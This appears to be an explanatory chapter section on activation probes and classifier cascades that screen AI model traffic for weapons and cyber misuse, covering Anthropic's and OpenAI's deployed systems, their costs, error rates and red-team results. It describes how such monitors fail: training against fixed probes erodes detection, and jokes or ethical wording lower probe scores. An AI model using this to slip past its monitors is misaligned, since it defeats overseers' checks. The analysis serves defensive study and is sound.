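Training a model against its own detector can also change the model in ways that make the detector less effective, even when no user is trying to avoid detection. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) confirms this for probes that stay fixed during training. A lower alarm rate after such training is therefore poor evidence that the model behaves better.

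The same study found that repeatedly updating the probes during training limited the damage. The models became less harmful or more honest, and a newly trained probe could still detect the property about as well as before. But a new probe needs reliable labels, which are hard to get for a property like deception. The experiments also covered only two properties in a few open models.

A developer who wants to use probes in training should therefore keep at least one separate monitor that has no influence on training, even indirectly. For example, if the developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alarms, this favours versions whose misbehaviour the monitor misses. The separate monitor should preferably use different training examples and read different layers or the output text, because a close copy of the training probe would probably miss the same misbehaviour.

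## Similarity detectors inside deployed safety systems

Stable Diffusion's safety checker blacks out a picture if even one cosine similarity exceeds its threshold, so every false alarm affects the user. In the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI described in 2026, an alarm only sends the conversation to a slower, more accurate check, and the conversation continues if that check finds nothing wrong.

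### What a second check does to false alarms

The service in the earlier example receives 10 million requests a day, 100 of them harmful, and its detector raises 90 correct alarms and about 10,000 false ones. If a language model reviews every alarm and confirms 95% of the correct ones and 1% of the false ones, about 86 correct alarms and 100 false ones remain. The share of alarms that are correct rises from 0.9% to 46%. The reviewer reads only about one request in 1,000, so the service can use a much larger model for review than it could run on all its traffic.

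The 1% is the optimistic part of this example. The reviewer sees only requests that the detector has already scored as suspicious, and many of these will be hard cases, such as legitimate security questions. A model that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary traffic may do much worse on them:

| False alarms that the reviewer confirms | False alarms left | Share of remaining alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
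| 1% | 100 | 46% |
| 5% | 500 | 15% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 8% |

The reviewer also can't recover the ten harmful requests that the detector missed, so the combined recall is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%, which is lower than that of either stage. A developer can raise recall by lowering the detector's threshold. Suppose the detector then catches 98 harmful requests but flags 5% of the harmless ones. If the reviewer still wrongly confirms 1% of the harmless requests it sees, it confirms 93 correct alarms and 5,000 false ones. The system catches about eight more harmful requests, but it needs 50 times as much reviewing and produces up to 50 times as many false alarms. The increase in false alarms would probably be smaller, because the additional requests have lower scores and should be easier to dismiss.

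If the detector costs almost nothing to run and sends a share f of the traffic to the reviewer, the system costs about f times as much as running the reviewer on everything. The total therefore depends far more on f than on the detector's own cost.

### Training a screening probe on invented conversations

A new service has no traffic to collect training examples from. McKenzie and colleagues trained their probe for high-stakes conversations entirely on text written by GPT-4o. Their first attempts relied too heavily on particular words to convey the stakes, so they had GPT-4o generate a range of situations first, then write several messages for each in different tones, lengths, languages and styles. GPT-4o also rated the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and the team discarded messages rated 4 to 7 or whose rating GPT-4o was unsure of. Finally, they used a classifier based only on word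 counts to help find and remove messages in which words like "minor" or "trivial" revealed the stakes.

The probe reached an average AUC above 0.91 on six datasets from other sources, including medical notes, mental health conversations and records of tool use. It did better than Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B prompted to judge the stakes, but worse than the larger Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B prompted to do the same. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B also tended to beat it. GPT-4o labelled the test data too, and the team again removed the ambiguous cases, so the AUC mostly measures agreement with GPT-4o on clear examples. People who checked a sample largely agreed with GPT-4o's labels.

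Adding 32 real, labelled conversations from the intended setting to the probe's training data improved it markedly, and with more of them it outperformed the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The language models did not get the same extra training, so this doesn't show that the labels are better used to train a probe than a language model.

Despite the filtering, single words could mislead the probe. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, and the classification changed when the team removed the word "emergency". Jokes could lower the score of a serious request, and so could ethical vocabulary, as in a message advocating "responsible money laundering". A reviewer that reads the whole text can correct a false alarm, but it can correct a lowered score only if the score is still high enough for the system to escalate the request.

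Although the probe uses almost no compute, the cascades that McKenzie and colleagues built around it typically reduced compute only by a factor of two or three at equal accuracy, because the second monitor still had to read a share f of the conversations. In the cascade described earlier, f was 40%, which limits the reduction to a factor of 1/0.4, or 2.5. No cascade outperformed the strongest monitor, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, when it ran on every conversation.

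### How Anthropic trained its production probe

Anthropic got the share much lower in a system that screens conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its filters are called constitutional classifiers because Anthropic generates their training data from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what is allowed. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first version increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published in January 2026, describes a successor built around a linear probe.

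The probe reads the activations of every layer. At each token, the team joins the activations from all layers into one long vector ψ and computes

z = w · ψ + b

For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, the vector w has 188,416 weights, and scoring a token takes about 377,000 operations. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. Probes on fewer layers miss more attacks. A vector that spans all layers is still a concept vector, but it doesn't correspond to a direction at any single point in the model.

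The team then averages z over a rolling window of 16 tokens. Shorter and much longer windows worked less well. Labels are a harder problem, because each one covers a whole exchange (a prompt and its reply), while the probe has to score every token so that it can stop a reply partway through. A harmful exchange often starts harmlessly, so an ordinary loss that penalises every low score in an exchange labelled harmful trains the probe to give harmless openings high scores.

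The solution is to weight the tokens. Write z̄ₜ for the averaged score at token t, and let ℓₜ be the usual logistic regression loss at that token. Training minimises

loss = Σ wₜ ℓₜ, where wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₖ e^(z̄ₖ/τ)

with τ = 1. High-scoring tokens get nearly all the weight. Suppose an exchange has 100 positions with an averaged score of −4 and one with a score of +4:

| Label of the exchange | Ordinary average loss | Weighted loss |
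|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.98 | 0.15 |
| Harmless | 0.06 | 3.89 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe worked correctly, because it gave low scores during the harmless opening and one high score. The ordinary average still produces a large penalty, while the weighted loss produces a very small one. If the exchange is harmless, the one high score would have blocked a legitimate reply. That mistake adds little to the ordinary average because the other 100 scores are correct, but it counts almost in full in the weighted loss. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks in the team's tests, and using both worked best.

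### Two detectors with different mistakes

The team compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to get past Anthropic's safeguards. The larger classifier was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and the other was about a third of its size. The team set each detector's threshold so that it refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The probe let through about 1.4% of the attacks, fewer than the smaller classifier and slightly more than the larger one.

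The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did. *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not give a rate for these errors, but one would expect them from entanglement, since a chemistry question shares much of its subject matter with a request for a chemical weapon. Even if a system refuses only 0.1% of general conversations, it may refuse a far higher share of those with chemists.

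Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone, and more than combining the two classifiers. The probe's rankings of the exchanges also correlated less with the larger classifier's than the smaller classifier's did. All three learned from similar data, so the difference presumably arises because the classifiers process the text with their own networks, while the probe uses what the protected model has already computed. The team chose the weights for each pair on the same exchanges it used to report results, which makes the combinations look slightly better than they are. For the probe and the larger classifier, however, equal weights were already close to the best.

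In the production system, the probe scores every exchange and sends those above a threshold to a classifier fine-tuned from Haiku 4.5, which reads the prompt and reply together. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The probe's score is therefore used twice, first to choose which exchanges to escalate and again in the verdict. The classifier can still clear an exchange that the probe flagged, but the higher the probe's score, the lower the classifier's score has to be. If the final threshold were 0, an exchange with a probe score of 1 would pass if the classifier scored it below −1.2, while one with a probe score of 4 would need a classifier score below −4.9.

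### What the production results show

Anthropic ran the system in the background on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%, or fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges. Used alone at the same threshold, the probe would have blocked everything it escalated.

In the previous version, a small language model read all traffic and sent about 10% of it to a classifier that cost roughly three times as much to run. If the small model's cost is 1, the total was 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3, and the small model accounted for 77% of it. Replacing the small model with a nearly free probe that escalates 5.5% of traffic cuts the total about eightfold, to 0.055 × 3 = 0.165. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

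*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is a single method that gets the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
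| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with the probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is convincing because it is large and simple arithmetic accounts for most of it. The refusal rates are less impressive. Anthropic presents 0.05% as an 87% reduction from the 0.38% it had reported for its first classifiers, but the reduction is about a third when compared with its rebuilt version of that system. Both intermediate systems also refused less than the final one. The four systems protected different models, so small differences in these rates may have other causes.

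The evidence on robustness is even weaker. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to discover. Nobody found a method that worked on all eight questions. But if the final system had been as vulnerable per attempt as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. That calculation treats attempts as independent, although testers learn from their failures. The test questions and rewards also changed between campaigns. The results suggest that the probe made the system much cheaper to run without an obvious loss of protection, but they don't establish that it made the system safer than the earlier cascade.

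### OpenAI's activation classifiers

OpenAI introduced detectors of this kind with the GPT-5.6 models in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls them activation classifiers and describes two uses, both concerned with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons. The classifiers run on Sol and Terra, the two larger models, but not on Luna, the cheapest.

The first use is to interrupt a reply. While the model writes, the classifiers monitor its activations for patterns that suggest harmful content is coming. When they find one, the system stops sending text to the user, and a separate check determines whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks the reply; otherwise, the text resumes. A false alarm briefly delays the reply. OpenAI reserves this method for higher-risk uses.

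The second use covers all conversations. A first tier of fast classifiers checks only whether a conversation concerns relevant topics in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. On Sol and Terra, some of these classifiers read activations and others are updated versions of the topic classifiers from earlier models. If any classifier flags a conversation, it goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model that identifies which category of OpenAI's threat list, if any, the reply belongs to and blocks high-risk replies.

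OpenAI reports recall for the whole system on a deliberately difficult set of examples:

| | Prompts | Replies | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 87.7% | 89.7% | 94.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 74.9% | 79.8% | 80.6% |

Assuming "overall" means that the system caught either the prompt or the reply, independent misses would give overall figures of about 98.7% and 94.9%. The actual figures are lower, especially for cybersecurity, where checking the prompt as well as the reply added less than one percentage point. The two checks apparently miss many of the same conversations, as one might expect if both depend on the same reviewer.

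The UK AI Security Institute tested the cyber safeguards and, in every round up to the launch, found methods that bypassed them across many forbidden requests, often within hours. It had unusually good access, including the safety reasoner's written reasoning and immediate feedback on the classifiers' verdicts. OpenAI worked to close the gaps that the institute reported, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones. These tests also covered the whole system, so they don't show whether the activation classifiers, the reviewer or the model's own refusals failed.

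OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the activation classifiers among the improvements that made the GPT-5.6 safeguards more robust against cyber abuse. It says that for GPT-6 Astra the company put more work into training the model itself to refuse. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also keeps the same classifiers and the same two tiers, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

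OpenAI describes its activation classifiers only as a defence against misuse. To detect Astra acting against its user's wishes, the company uses a different monitor that reviews the model's written reasoning, its actions and the conversation text. OpenAI concludes in the system card that auditing needs techniques beyond reading Astra's written reasoning, because that reasoning has become harder to monitor. Activation classifiers would be an obvious candidate if OpenAI could get reliable labels for misaligned behaviour.

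OpenAI's documents don't state whether the classifiers are linear probes or closer to the non-linear designs in the Gemini study, which layers and tokens they read, what data OpenAI trained them on, or where it set the thresholds. The documents also give no figures for how often the classifiers pause a reply, how many of those pauses are false alarms, or how much harmful content the classifiers catch on their own. OpenAI explains that it keeps some details of its safeguards in an internal report because they could help attackers. That concern is reasonable, but without these details, outsiders can't judge how well the classifiers work.

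### Finding the subject first and the purpose second

Anthropic uses a similar division of labour for cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever it flags as related to cybersecurity. A language model's verdict, combined with the probe's, then determines whether the conversation is blocked. The card does not specify that this probe is linear, though it mentions elsewhere that Anthropic uses linear probes for monitoring.

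Both companies use the detector as the first stage of a cascade, where its task is to recognize a request's subject. This suits a concept vector, which often responds to the subject of a request more than to its purpose. The same tendency is a serious fault in a filter meant to stop only attacks. The second stage can then apply rules that would be difficult to express as a direction. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code, which mostly helps defenders, but not in compiled programs, where the same work more often helps attackers.

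On most of Anthropic's products, the system passes a blocked request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model with weaker hacking abilities. A user whose harmless request sets off the filter still gets an answer, so Anthropic can tolerate more false alarms than if the system refused. Anthropic deliberately keeps a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, whose filter blocks fewer defensive coding tasks than Fable 5's did but more than the filter for the less capable Claude Opus 5. The acceptable error rate therefore depends partly on what the protected model could do if the filter missed something.

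### Maintaining a deployed detector

Even a good detector needs revision when the rules behind it change. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions because it could not yet separate out the dangerous ones precisely. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the first major correction. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules with expert advice, generated new training data from those rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the system then passed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Part of that reduction comes from a change in policy, since the new rules set out in detail which harmless uses to allow. Anthropic also checked that the classifier still generally reacted to dangerous content, but it published no recall figures, so the effect on missed dangerous requests is unknown.

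The announcement discusses classifiers in general and doesn't mention a probe. In a cascade with a probe, new rules can require new labels for both stages. A probe can also become outdated when the model changes. OpenAI trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. A classifier that reads only text can, in principle, be used with the next model unchanged.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that ordinary software bugs found during development and testing could let harmful requests past classifiers that worked correctly. It recommends testing the complete system end to end and having people regularly try to break it.

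### Comparing the families

The most practical difference between the families is who can use them. A CLIP filter needs only the finished picture, so a website can run one on images from any source. A probe needs the model's activations. Anyone who runs an open model can get these, but only the company that runs a closed model has access to them, so a business that uses a closed model through an ordinary interface can't add its own probe.

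Probes take little compute only when the model whose activations they read is already running. Running a 70-billion-parameter model just to obtain its activations would take about 140 billion operations per token, nearly nine times as many as an 8-billion-parameter classifier that reads the text. CLIP filters always require an extra run of the image encoder, but the encoder is small compared with most image generators.

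Translating activations into text takes too much compute for the first stage of a cascade, because a language model has to write a description of each activation examined. The method is better suited to investigating selected conversations.

| Detector | Data needed | Cost per input | Access needed | Typical errors | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP filter | A description of the concept or labelled pictures, plus permitted pictures for the thresholds | One run of an image encoder | The finished picture | Misses small details, ignores negation, reacts to associated content | New thresholds when the encoder or the type of picture changes |
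| Linear probe | A few hundred labelled examples or more, including hard negatives | Almost nothing if the model already runs | The model's activations | Reacts to wording or subject instead of purpose | A test after every model update, and often a new probe or threshold |
| Attention or polynomial probe | Labelled examples, ideally with inputs as long as those in use | Slightly more than a linear probe | The model's activations | As for linear probes, though often fewer | As for linear probes |
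| Sparse autoencoder probe | Labelled examples and a large autoencoder trained on the model | One run of the autoencoder's encoder | The model's activations | Relies on features that fail in other languages or styles | A new or retested autoencoder after a model update |
| Distance from normal activations | A large sample of ordinary traffic | Small, about 17 million multiplications for 4,096 numbers | The model's activations | Flags unusual inputs, misses forbidden ones that look ordinary | A new estimate when the traffic or the model changes |
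| Descriptions of activations in words | No labels for particular concepts, but extensive training of a second model | High, because a language model writes each description | The model's activations, and its weights for training | Invents details, omits rare ones | Retesting and probably retraining for each new model |
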